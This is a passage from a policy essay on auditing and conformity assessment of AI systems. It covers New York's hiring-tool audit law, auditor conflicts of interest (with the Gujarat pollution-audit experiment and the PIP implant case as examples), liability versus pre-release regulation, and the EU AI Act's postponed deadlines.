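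According to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller also found that the law allows proactive enforcement, but that DCWP rarely used it. DCWP could therefore have enforced the law more actively without new legislation. The Comptroller's finding corrects the Cornell study, in which Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave DCWP no power to investigate proactively.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to train staff, track complaints properly, monitor whether employers renew their audits, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools in its investigations. It declined to research why there were so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to investigate all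 17 potential violations. These refusals matter even though DCWP accepted most of the recommendations, because a better complaints system is little help to people who do not know they have grounds to complain. Timko and Schmidt still expect stricter enforcement, which would benefit their firm, DCI Consulting Group, because it sells audits under this law.

The agency's leadership has since changed. *Don’t Try This in New York City*, a November 2026 alert from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division under Commissioner Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (October 2026) reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing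 laws. An agency with data analysts could check the published ratios itself, a considerable change from the period the Comptroller examined.

### Do the audits of online platforms work better?

The Digital Services Act avoids some of these problems. The European Commission designates the very large platforms and search engines that need an audit, so a company cannot decide for itself that the duty does not apply.

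An audit's overall opinion is a poor guide to how well a platform complies, because a single negative conclusion makes the whole opinion negative. A platform that fails one minor duty receives the same overall opinion as one that fails them all. If an auditor examines 50 duties and a platform has an independent 98 per cent chance of a positive conclusion on each, its chance of a positive overall opinion is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent.

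A negative opinion may not mean that the auditor found a violation. In its audit of X, BDO reached no conclusion on ten provisions because it did not want to prejudge the Commission's investigation. BDO had good reason for this, but the public had most reason to want an independent view on those provisions. Counting negative opinions across platforms would mix such cases with proven failures, so the conclusions on individual duties are much more informative.

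Positive audit conclusions are also hard to compare because each platform sets its own benchmarks. New York's law, by contrast, prescribes the calculation but sets no standard for judging the result.

Platforms, unlike New York employers, must respond to their auditors' recommendations. If a platform responds by promising to improve a page of explanations, a later audit would still need to test whether the explanations became more accurate.

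### Which failures could a better law fix?

Much of what went wrong in New York resulted from choices the city made that other lawmakers could avoid. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers register an audit with the enforcing agency before they use a covered tool. The agency would publish all the audits in one place and keep the old ones. Registration would make it much harder for employers to withhold an audit because they disliked the result. Employers could still claim that the law didn't cover their tools, so lawmakers would also need to widen the definition of a covered tool or require employers to justify the claim.

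The metric is fairly easy to improve. Auditors could calculate selection rates at the cut-off the employer actually uses and at other points in the range of scores. For the CV tool, they would compare the share of men who reach the top 30 with the share of women who do. They could also report results separately for each employer and show how much missing data might change those results. Audits could cover age and disability too, although applicants may be even less willing to disclose a disability than their race.

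A city has less power over access because it can regulate local employers, but the providers that hold the models and training data are often elsewhere. Wright and colleagues note that under New York's law, neither the employer nor its auditor typically has direct access to the data and software needed for a full audit. A national law could impose duties on providers as well. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that the New York rules also let auditors decide what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Some auditors have set themselves higher standards. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), whose authors have carried out audits under the law, treats examining the company's governance and risk assessment as a prerequisite for rigorous statistical analysis.

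Other difficulties would remain under almost any law. Applicants can refuse to state their race, and many have good reasons to, so auditors can only estimate the missing data. Ratios for small groups will be unreliable even with complete data, and pooling data across employers to make the ratios more reliable can hide what a particular employer does.

An impact ratio also can't show why a difference exists. If the CV tool advances women at 70 per cent of the men's rate, it may be marking down CVs with employment gaps, or the women who applied for that job may have had less of the required experience. An auditor would have to change the CVs and rerun the tool to tell these apart.

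The New York results are therefore stronger evidence against this law than against audits in general. Few employers published an audit, the agency rarely checked those that did, and the calculation often had little to do with how employers chose whom to interview. The results provide hardly any evidence on how well auditors can verify explanations, because the law did not require auditors to verify them.

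## Can an assessor be independent of the company that pays?

In New York, the employer chooses and pays the auditor of its hiring tool. An auditor who reports poor ratios may lose next year's contract, and perhaps other clients too. Every kind of assessment, before or after release, has some version of this conflict of interest.

The conflict of interest is clearest under internal control. The provider of the CV tool wants to start selling it, and the employee who checks the file works for that provider, which loses money if the tool fails the check. A notified body is a separate organisation, but the maker of a face-recognition system chooses which body to apply to and pays its fees. A body known for refusing certificates may get fewer applications. The auditor of a large online platform is in much the same position as the New York auditor, but could lose a bigger client.

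*Outsider Oversight* (2022), a review of how audits work in other industries, concludes that an outside audit may be little different from a company checking itself if the company selects and pays the auditor, sets the scope and access, and has little obligation to act on the findings. Two providers of hiring software came close to this. Pymetrics helped frame the questions for its own "cooperative audit". HireVue controlled the scope of an audit it had commissioned, handled the publicity, and required people to sign a non-disclosure agreement before reading the results. The findings may still have been right, but readers cannot tell which difficult questions the auditors did not ask.

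The same review cites evidence from other markets, such as car emissions testing. Car owners tend to stop using stations that fail their cars, and stations with more to sell their customers pass more cars that should fail. Such studies can't fully separate the effect of payment from other differences between assessors, but an experiment in India separated them better.

### An experiment with 473 factories

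From 1996, the state of Gujarat required factories with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor, who measured their pollution three times a year and reported to the state regulator. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a market in which a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200). This was less than the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors were probably making them up.

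The researchers took all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions and randomly chose 233 of them for a new system. The other 240 continued to hire and pay their own auditors. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly. Factories under the old system paid about 24,000 on average.
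- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, without warning the factory.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also made unannounced checks at factories under the old system, so the researchers could compare the two groups.

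| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat readings of airborne particles just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles. The repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

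Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. This pattern makes sense because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for factories far above the limits. The size of the average effect is less certain than the effect on false reports because it depends partly on a few very dirty factories in the comparison group. Capping the most extreme 1 per cent of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations.

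Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests that this change helped, but they did not randomise it separately. They doubt that some of the changes would work alone. A factory could still bribe an auditor it had not chosen if nobody repeated the measurements, and auditors known for leniency would still win business if factories chose their own.

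The old system's rules had looked sound. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports.

### Would it work for AI?

An AI auditor who hopes to be hired again has the same incentive, but repeating an AI audit could be easier than repeating a pollution reading. A factory's emissions may change in the ten days or so between two visits, while a stored version of the CV tool will usually give the same CV the same score. An authority could recheck a fifth of the rejection letters that an auditor had approved without visiting the employer, though it would need the old version of the tool and good logs.

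The scheme would also need an agreed right answer. The colleges in Gujarat measured the same pollutants as the auditors, by the same methods, against fixed limits. Two honest assessors of the CV tool could disagree about the main reason an applicant was rejected because they compared her with different populations. Paying auditors for accuracy would then reward them for guessing which comparison the second assessor preferred. The scheme would suit New York's impact ratios better, since the law prescribes how to calculate them.

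Enforcement matters too. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had the water or electricity cut off at least once at about 10 per cent of the factories. New York employers had much less to fear, so making audits there more honest would probably have changed their behaviour less. Most of the factories made textiles, so it was fairly easy to set one fee for all of them. A fair fee for auditing a CV tool might be far too low for a face-recognition system. Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors.

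### The PIP breast implants

The Gujarat auditors examined factories that were already running, whereas the French company PIP needed a notified body's approval before it could sell its breast implants. PIP appointed TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017), TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants inspected.

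In 2010, the French authorities established that PIP had used industrial silicone that did not meet quality standards. About 300,000 women had received the implants, according to DW's *ECJ rules against woman given faulty breast implants* (2017). One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, had hers removed and sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that the delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved silicone.

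The CJEU held that a notified body had no general duty under the medical devices directive to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. The body did have a "duty to be alert", which required it to take all necessary steps if it had evidence that a device might not comply. This is a weak safeguard on its own, because an assessor that never looks at the records or the product is unlikely to find such evidence.

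The CJEU also held that notified bodies are there to protect patients, but that national law determines when patients can claim compensation from them. National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies* reports that a court in Toulon had already found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, regardless of whether PIP had deceived it, while German courts had rejected such claims.

The PIP case shows that an assessment before sale can miss a basic fact about a product if the assessor relies on what the manufacturer chooses to present. It does not prove that TÜV Rheinland was lenient because PIP paid it. The directive did not generally require TÜV Rheinland to do more than it did, and a company that hides its raw materials can mislead an honest inspector. The AI Act's rules are stronger in one respect, because a notified body that is not satisfied with a provider's tests must run its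 own. But the body, which the provider pays, decides whether it is satisfied.

### Would more documentation help?

Lawmakers could require more documentation instead of changing who picks the assessor, but Burnat and Davidson (2026) argue in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* that adding documents to a process the provider controls need not amount to independent verification. For instance, the CV tool's manual, test report and declaration of conformity may all rest on the same test. If that test left out applicants with employment gaps, a fourth document based on it would not show how the tool treats them either.

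Their argument rests on a model in which a provider decides how much to spend on making its system less harmful. The provider weighs this cost against the penalty it expects to pay:

expected penalty = F × q × (p + Δ)

Here F is the scale of the penalty and q is the probability that the system causes harm. The term p is the probability that the provider's openness and the customer's monitoring produce usable evidence, and Δ is the extra exposure from independent audits. The provider can influence p by making its system easier or harder to examine. In the model, the provider is only as open as customers or the law demand, because any further openness costs money and makes a penalty more likely. Customers who cannot easily switch to another provider gain less from discovering a fault, so they monitor less, which also lowers p.

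In the paper's numerical example, the probability of harm is 0.6 if the provider does nothing. Without independent audits, it falls to 0.37 when customers find it hard to switch and to 0.27 when switching is easier. With both easier switching and strong independent audits, it falls to zero. These numbers illustrate the model and are not estimates for any real market.

Stricter openness requirements also reduce harm in the model, so the provider's documents are still useful, and the argument is only against relying on them alone. Hiring an auditor does not automatically solve the problem either. Burnat and Davidson warn that auditors and the companies they audit can share an interest in appearing rigorous, and an audit shaped by that interest adds little to Δ.

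### Which remedies do AI laws use?

Lawmakers have adopted some of the remedies for dependent assessors, but seldom the ones that the Gujarat experiment tested.

| Remedy | EU AI Act (notified bodies) | Digital Services Act (platform audits) | New York's hiring law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority chooses the assessor | In a few cases | No | No |
| Pooled fees | No | No | No |
| Rotation | No | After ten consecutive years | No |
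| Limits on other business with the company | Ban on consultancy | No related non-audit work for a year before or after | No part in developing or distributing the tool, and no financial interest in the company |
| Accreditation | Yes, through designation | No | No |
| Random repeat checks | No | No | No |
| Liability to those harmed | Compulsory insurance; national law decides claims | No special rule | No special rule |
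| Access for outside researchers | No | Yes, for vetted researchers | No |

Assigning an assessor to a company removes the assessor's reward for being lenient, because the company can't take its business elsewhere. The AI Act does this for systems intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities and, in the European Commission's text, for the EU's own institutions. Most other providers choose their own notified body, and even when the Commission has a notified body run the tests, the provider still pays. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) suggests giving early access to general-purpose models to auditors the provider did not select.

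**Pooled fees** are missing from all three laws. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) recommends funding both public AI safety institutes and outside auditors with a mix of public money and industry fees. The Gujarat experiment suggests that the fee must also cover the cost of the work, because auditors paid too little from the pool would have a new reason to skip the measurements.

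**Limits on other business** are meant to stop an assessor from going easy on a client to keep its other fees. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned both audit and consulting fees from the energy company Enron. Many people think its fear of losing that income contributed to accounts that overstated Enron's profits by $1.5 billion. *Article 31* in the European Commission's text bars notified bodies from consultancy that might compromise their independence, and from directly helping to design or market high-risk systems. The Digital Services Act also forbids fees that depend on the audit's result. Neither rule covers an assessor that depends on one client for its ordinary fees. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that other fields set a threshold for one client's share of a firm's annual fees, typically 10 or 15 per cent. At 15 per cent, a firm earning €2 million a year could take no more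 than €300,000 from one client, which a small specialist in AI audits might find difficult.

The evidence on **rotating auditors** is mixed. *Outsider Oversight* cites an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits in which inspectors were more lenient with suppliers they had inspected before. But new auditors have to learn how the company works, and one study of financial audits found few benefits from changing the partner in charge. The ten-year limit in the Digital Services Act cannot force out any auditor before the 2030s. Gujarat's three-year limit was much stricter, but auditors there still reported most factories that exceeded the particle pollution standard as compliant.

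Accreditation mainly keeps out incompetent assessors. The AI Act requires notified bodies to have permanent access to qualified staff and documented procedures for impartiality, but it does not change who chooses them. Supervising accredited assessors closely may do more. After Enron, the United States created a board to oversee the auditors of public companies. A study cited in *Outsider Oversight* found that auditors the board could inspect did better work than those it could not, most of whom were foreign. *Outsider Oversight* recommends a similar board for AI audits.

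The most important omission is probably a requirement for repeat checks. Patients in 205 English hospitals noticed that wards were cleaner during inspection periods, so announced visits alone can make conditions look better than they usually are. All three laws let authorities investigate, but none requires them to repeat a random sample of assessments. The nearest example is the New York State Comptroller's repeat of the city agency's review, which found far more potential violations than the agency had. This tested the agency more than the auditors, but it shows that a second examiner can find much more in the same material.

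**Liability** would give assessors a reason to avoid missing faults. The AI Act requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance unless the state accepts the liability or does the assessment itself. The medical devices directive contained a similar duty, but the CJEU held that the duty did not by itself entitle patients to compensation. A shopper harmed by a wrongly certified face-recognition system would therefore probably have to rely on national law, and the outcome could differ between countries.

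**Outside researchers** need not depend on the company, but it can often block their work. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to New York University researchers who were studying its advertising, and Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act now gives vetted researchers a right to data from very large platforms. The AI Act gives no one a comparable right to study the CV tool. Even if it did, researchers would choose the systems that interested them, so many ordinary tools would go unexamined.

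### Why let providers check themselves?

The CV tool's provider has the model, the training data and the engineers who built it. An outsider would need weeks to learn what those engineers already know, and might still overlook the page layouts that the software misreads. Stein and colleagues accept that the most independent auditors may be less efficient and flexible than private ones. They compared nine auditing regimes, mostly in the United States, and found public bodies more involved where the potential harm to outsiders was high, the risks were uncertain, the information was sensitive and compliance was costly to verify. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in every stage of the audit, while for radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence under the authorities' supervision.

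Hiring tools fall somewhere in between. They can harm applicants who had no say in choosing them, but an assessor can test for many of their faults fairly cheaply by changing details in CVs and comparing the results. The comparison between arrangements describes what governments do, so it cannot show which arrangement works best.

Delay and cost are stronger arguments, at least for now. In 2026 Team-NB, an association of notified bodies with an interest in the subject, expected that designation under the AI Act might begin only in early 2027. If every hiring tool needed a certificate by December 2027, good tools could be delayed along with bad ones. Small providers would find the fees hardest to bear.

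Defenders of self-assessment can also point out that the provider signs the declaration and takes sole responsibility for it. An outside certificate might tempt the provider to blame the assessor when something goes wrong. But responsibility motivates a provider to fix a fault only if it expects somebody to find it. Suppose a fault would cost €400,000 to fix and could lead to a fine of €15 million. On financial grounds alone, the provider has reason to fix it only if the chance of being fined is above about 2.7 per cent. Without outside inspections, and with most of the evidence in the provider's files, the chance could easily be lower.

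Tax collection offers some evidence on this point. *Outsider Oversight* cites research showing that people are far more likely to comply with tax law when banks and employers also report their income to the authorities. Taxpayers still fill in their own returns, but they know someone else has supplied the same figures.

Self-assessment of AI could work in a similar way. Providers would keep doing the detailed testing, and an authority would repeat a small random sample of it. If the authority re-examined 5 per cent of hiring tools each year and caught 80 per cent of serious faults in them, a provider whose tool had a serious fault would have a 4 per cent chance of a fine each year. The expected fine would be €600,000, more than the cost of the repair. Smaller companies face lower maximum fines, so they would need more frequent checks to have the same incentive. The results of these checks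 would also help the Commission decide whether hiring tools need an outside assessment.

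## When is it better to check before release, and when after?

An authority that re-examines a sample of hiring tools each year can catch a faulty one only after it has ranked real applicants. A check before release could spare those applicants, but it delays good tools as well as bad ones and misses faults that only appear in use. Since the 1980s, economists have studied a similar choice between setting safety rules in advance and letting people sue for harm afterwards.

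### Safety rules or lawsuits?

Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) lists four factors that affect this choice: who knows more about the risk, whether the party that causes harm can pay for it, whether anyone will sue, and what each system costs to run.

Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) works out the first three mathematically. A company can spend money on care, which makes an accident less likely. Ideally it would choose the level of care that minimises:

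cost of care + chance of an accident × harm

A company that only has lawsuits to fear minimises something else:

cost of care + chance of an accident × chance of being sued × (the harm or the company's assets, whichever is smaller)

Suppose a defect in a small provider's hiring tool could do €10 million of harm. The provider has assets of €2 million and a 20 per cent chance of being sued, so it expects to pay 0.2 × €2 million, or €400,000, if the harm occurs. It will therefore take only as much care as if the harm were one twenty-fifth of its real size.

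Both weaknesses could arise with AI. Shavell points out that victims may not sue when harm is hard to trace or spread over many people. The applicant whom the CV tool ranked 212th cannot easily find out that it misread her page layout, and a lawsuit over one lost chance at a job would rarely be worth the cost. A company may also be unable to pay compensation. PIP, which made the faulty breast implants, became insolvent, which is partly why patients sought compensation from its assessor.

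Rules set in advance avoid these problems because a company must comply before it starts. But in Shavell's model the regulator cannot tell how risky each company is, so it sets one standard for all, suited to the average risk. Companies with safer products then spend more on care than is worthwhile, and companies with riskier ones spend too little. Under liability, each company can act on what it knows about its own product.

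But sometimes the regulator knows more than the company. Shavell extends the model to a case in which the harm depends partly on something only the regulator can see. Companies that underestimate the harm take too little care even if they expect to pay for all of it, and a rule can correct their mistake. For example, an authority that has found the same bias in ten CV tools knows something that the provider of the eleventh may not.

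Shavell concludes that it is generally best to combine a rule with the threat of lawsuits, and to make the rule less strict than it would need to be without them. The rule sets a minimum, and the threat of lawsuits leads the riskier companies to exceed it. This works only if the threat is serious enough to change what some companies do. If victims rarely sue or companies have few assets, the threat adds nothing in the model, and the rule has to be as strict as if it stood alone. Hiring tools may be close to that case.

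Conformity assessments and audits do not correspond exactly to Shavell's two options. A conformity assessment checks whether a provider has followed a rule. An audit after release does not compensate victims, but it can strengthen liability by producing the evidence they need to sue. An audit is much less useful for this if the company keeps it private.

The fourth factor, the cost of running the system, tends to favour acting after release when harm is rare. Every provider has to pay for a check before release, including the many whose tools are sound, whereas legal costs arise only when someone sues. The cost of audits after release falls in between, since a law can require them of every provider or only of a sample.

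Checks before release can also benefit companies. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that courts make errors, so lawsuits are unpredictable and discourage companies from entering a market or innovating. Society can therefore benefit from finding out in advance how risky companies are and setting safety standards on that basis. This seems relevant to explanations of AI decisions, where two honest experts can disagree about the main reason for a rejection. But an earlier check makes lawsuits more predictable for a provider only if courts give it weight, and a court has less reason to trust a provider's own declaration than a notified body's certificate.

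For AI, the choice also depends on whether the harm can be undone, how fast the system changes and what effects a delay would have. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) cites the legal scholars Matthew Scherer and Margot Kaminski, who argue that regulating in advance can shape how companies design systems, and so prevent harm instead of only compensating for it. Scherer adds that harm from an AI system can be hard to limit once the system exists, but that this doesn't make its development harder to regulate. The argument for regulating in advance is strongest when the harm is irreversible. A video platform can replace a bad recommendation within seconds, but a hospital may not be able to help a patient whom its software wrongly sent to the back of the queue.

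*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that even sophisticated checks before release cannot reliably anticipate harms that emerge only when people use a system. This argument and the case for checking before release can both be right, because they concern different faults. A check before release can find that a model marks down applications containing the word "women's", but it is unlikely to find that recruiters at one company have started to treat a score of 69 as a fail.

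### An example with invented figures

The simple model below uses invented figures to illustrate how these considerations trade off. It concerns a hiring tool that the provider could have checked either before release or a year later.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented figure |
|---|---|---|
| C | Cost of the check before release | €300,000 |
| D | Delay that this check causes | 2 months |
| B | Benefit lost per month of delay | €100,000 |
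| A | Cost of an audit after release | €100,000 |
| T | Time from release to the audit | 12 months |
| p | Chance that the tool has a serious defect | 0.1 |
| q | Chance that either check finds the defect | 0.6 |
| L | Harm that a defective tool does per month | €1 million |
| H | Time the tool stays in use | 36 months |

If the provider checks first, the expected cost is:

C + DB + p(1 − q)LH

The last term is the harm from a defect that the check misses, which continues for as long as the tool is in use. If the provider relies on an audit instead, the expected cost is:

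A + pqLT + p(1 − q)LH

A defect that the audit finds does harm for T months, and one that it misses does harm for H months. The last term is the same in both lines, so it drops out of the comparison. Checking first costs less when:

C + DB − A < pqLT

The left side is the extra cost of checking first, which is €300,000 + €200,000 − €100,000 = €400,000. The right side is the harm that checking first prevents, 0.1 × 0.6 × €1 million × 12 = €720,000. Checking first is therefore cheaper by €320,000.

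The result depends on timing. Waiting for the audit would be cheaper if it took place within about six and a half months. The audit would also be the better choice if a long queue at the assessor made the check before release take six months instead of two, because the check's extra cost would then be €800,000.

The calculation so far assumes that every defect is already there at release. Suppose instead that a share s of defects arises just afterwards, for example because recruiters misread the scores or applicants learn to fill their CVs with keywords. A check before release cannot find these, so they do harm for all H months. The expected cost of checking first becomes:

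C + DB + pL[(1 − s)(1 − q)H + sH]

The cost of relying on the audit does not change, because by then both kinds of defect are there to be found. Subtracting one from the other shows that checking first now costs less when:

C + DB − A < pqL(T − sH)

If a fifth of defects arise after release, the right side is 0.06 × €1 million × (12 − 0.2 × 36) = €288,000. This is less than €400,000, so the audit becomes the better choice. The two options break even when about 15 per cent of defects arise after release. A regulator would rarely know this share so precisely before that kind of system had been in use for some time.

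The provider could also do both, or neither. The table gives the total expected cost of each option over the 36 months.

| Option | All defects present at release | A fifth arise just after release |
|---|---|---|
| No check | €3.60 million | €3.60 million |
| Check before release only | €1.94 million | €2.37 million |
| Audit after 12 months only | €2.26 million | €2.26 million |
| Both, if the audit finds 60 per cent of the defects that the first check missed | €1.46 million | €1.72 million |
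| Both, if the audit misses everything that the first check missed | €2.04 million | €2.18 million |

Doing both checks costs the least in each column if the audit examines the system in a new way. If the auditor only repeats the provider's tests, the audit wastes money when all defects were present at release and is barely worth doing otherwise. An audit that follows a pre-release check should therefore use different tests, or at least data from real use.

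Irreversible harm strengthens the case for checking first. Suppose each defect also does €5 million of harm as soon as it appears, which no later audit can undo. For the four-fifths of defects present at release, the earlier check prevents an expected 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.6 × €5 million = €240,000 of this harm. Adding the €288,000 above gives €528,000, again more than the extra €400,000 that checking first costs.

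The model adds up costs regardless of who bears them, although the provider pays for the check and rejected applicants suffer most of the harm. If the provider expected to pay compensation for a tenth of that harm, the €720,000 in the first comparison would be worth only €72,000 to it, and it would not check first unless the law required it to. The model also assumes that repairs are free and immediate, and it leaves out the possibility that a provider builds a better tool because it expects a check. Finally, it puts a price on unfair rejections, which many people would refuse to do.

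It also assumes that both checks are equally good, which depends mostly on who carries them out. Suppose the provider checks its own tool for €50,000 without any delay, but has only a 30 per cent chance of finding a defect. If all defects are present at release, the expected cost is €2.57 million, more than for either the outside check or the audit, because missed defects cost far more than any of the fees. If the provider were as likely as an outsider to find a defect, the expected cost would be €1.49 million, less than for either alternative.

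Before full release, some providers can also find defects that appear only in use. The European Union's 2026 amendments let companies test high-risk AI for products such as medical devices in real-world conditions before it goes on sale. Providers of hiring tools could already do this. If a hiring tool is defective, a trial with one employer in twenty would expose applicants to about €50,000 of harm a month, instead of €1 million at full release. The trial could also show whether recruiters misread the tool's scores.

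Authorities can supervise such trials in a regulatory sandbox, where a company develops and tests a system under an agreed plan. In Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo doubts that many companies will volunteer. A participant that follows the plan in good faith is protected from fines, but it remains liable for any harm and receives no tax relief or similar reward. EU countries now have until August 2027 to open their first sandbox, a year later than planned.

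### What do real checks cost?

Estimates for the AI Act suggest that a check before release could be much cheaper than in the example. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, reports a Commission estimate that compliance adds €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems. The Commission's original 2021 impact assessment gave lower figures. For an average high-risk system costing about €170,000, it estimated €6,000 to €7,000 to meet the requirements and another €3,000 to €7,500 for verification.

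These are forecasts, since no provider has been through the process yet. Individual costs can also differ a lot from the average. A company's first high-risk system will probably cost more than its fifth, because the company can reuse its quality management procedures.

Even so, if the whole €40,400 counted as the cost of the check, the extra cost of checking first would fall from €400,000 to €140,400. Checking first would be the better choice even if a fifth of defects arose after release. Most of its cost would come from the two months' delay, so people who focus on fees when debating the AI Act may be overlooking the larger expense.

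Medical devices show how long the delay can become. Partly in response to the PIP scandal, the EU replaced its device directives with a stricter Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021. Notified bodies had to be designated again and then had to reassess thousands of devices already on sale. Certification has often taken more than a year. In 2023 the EU extended the deadlines for most older devices to the end of 2027 or 2028, largely because the notified bodies could not have assessed them all in time.

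The extension kept useful devices available to patients, but it also left many of them on the market under approvals from the old system, which had failed to catch PIP. So a check that is too slow can protect people less than a more modest one that assessors can carry out. A hiring tool would not face this queue, because its provider does the assessment. A face-recognition system might, and in the example a year's wait at €100,000 a month would cost €1.2 million, more than the harm that an early check prevents.

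The medical evidence is a limited guide to AI. It shows that assessors can become a bottleneck, but not how many dangerous devices the stricter assessments have stopped, and the comparison needs both.

### When is an updated system still the one assessed?

A check before release is of little use if the system then becomes a different system. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity in the European AI Act* (Ferrario, 2026) gives the example of a hospital that uses certified software to sort emergency patients into high and low priority.

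An outbreak of respiratory disease affects mainly older people, so the new patients no longer resemble those in the software's development data. The provider retrains the model every night for about a month. It also adds constraints to reduce differences between age groups, and a feature that explains what would have changed a patient's priority. The hospital's engineers make changes too, which the provider does not directly oversee.

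The software's accuracy stays stable, and the provider insists that it is the same system. But the clinicians notice that its explanations have become circular and no longer help them talk to patients' families. Many think the software needs a full and expensive reassessment. The provider has sold licences to twelve healthcare institutions in the country, so the decision affects more than one hospital.

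Ferrario argues that the Act's rule on substantial modifications in effect tests whether a system is still the same one, and proposes a more explicit test. Under this test, a system remains the same if it keeps its function and its commitments on matters such as accuracy, fairness and explainability, and meets those commitments to the same degree. An assessor who measured only the accuracy of the hospital's software would find nothing wrong. The software also keeps its function, but the new fairness constraints and explanations change its commitments, so it counts as a new system unless the provider had planned for these changes in the original assessment.

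This test is useful because it treats explanations as part of what an assessor approved. Its last condition is too strict if taken literally, since software whose accuracy improved from 90 to 92 per cent would no longer count as the same system. A regulator would have to decide how much variation to allow. Ferrario also suggests combining the different measures into a single level of trustworthiness. Better accuracy could then make up for worse explanations and hide the problem in the hospital, so separate limits for each measure would be safer.

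The same question arises for copies of a system that are in use at the same time. Ferrario finds no explicit test in the Act for whether two such copies count as the same system, and existing product laws do not provide one for software that is not part of a product. If an authority finds a fault in the triage software at one hospital, it has to decide whether the other eleven institutions must correct theirs too, although each may have adapted its copy.

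New York's pooled bias audits have a similar problem, because employers can use the same tool with different cut-off scores. An auditor could test the shared model once and then test each employer's settings separately.

Ferrario recommends that providers describe a system's purpose precisely enough for somebody to test it. For example, describing the CV tool's purpose as "ranks English-language CVs for office jobs" would show that using it on nurses' CVs needs another check, whereas "supports recruitment" would cover almost any change to the tool.

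A US law passed in December 2022 lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a medical device, which is practical for devices that change often. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one and what risks they carry. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The agency finalised its guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024.

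A plan for the triage software might allow retraining on new patients as long as accuracy stayed above 90 per cent in every age group. The overnight updates would then be permitted if the manufacturer ran the accuracy tests. The new explanation feature would need a separate application unless the plan had mentioned it.

Approving a plan for changes moves part of the later check forward, since the FDA examines the rules for changing the device instead of each change. The AI Act also exempts changes that the provider planned in advance from a new conformity assessment, but under internal control nobody outside the company reviews the plan. An approved plan covers only the changes that the manufacturer foresaw, and someone would have to inspect the test records after release to find out whether the manufacturer followed it.

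When a system changes in unplanned ways, a check before release becomes less informative to buyers with every update. A provider that retrains its CV tool each month without fixed limits might, after a year, have a system that no assessor has seen. Audits would then be more useful than another inspection of the original version, but they would have to be frequent. In the example, audits every six months would limit the harm from a new defect they catch to €6 million, compared with €12 million for yearly audits.

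### Was the EU right to postpone its checks?

In July 2026, the EU postponed the duties for hiring tools and other listed uses by 16 months and those for AI in products by a year. The official reason was that standards and national authorities were behind schedule, so keeping the original date risked adding costs for companies that outweighed the benefits.

The European Commission estimated that its proposed amendments would save companies, authorities and the public about €297 million to €433 million. This figure covers the whole package, including simpler paperwork for mid-sized companies, not just the delay. The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment because it considered the changes technical and saw no alternative policies it could meaningfully compare.

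That is hard to accept for the postponement, because the EU could have chosen a shorter delay or delayed only the systems that need an outside assessor. The Commission also expected no change in the Act's effect on fundamental rights, because the amendments left the requirements and the systems they cover largely as they were. That reasoning holds only once the rules apply, which the postponement delays by 16 months. There is an estimate of the savings, but none of the harm that earlier checks might have prevented.

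Supporters of the delay can point to the shortage of assessors. When the Commission proposed it, Hanane Taidi of the TIC Council, which represents assessment companies, told Euronews that many countries had missed the August 2025 deadline for designating their authorities (*European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027*, 2025). Without those authorities, countries could not notify assessment bodies. Enforcing the original date would have kept some systems off the market until an assessor became available.

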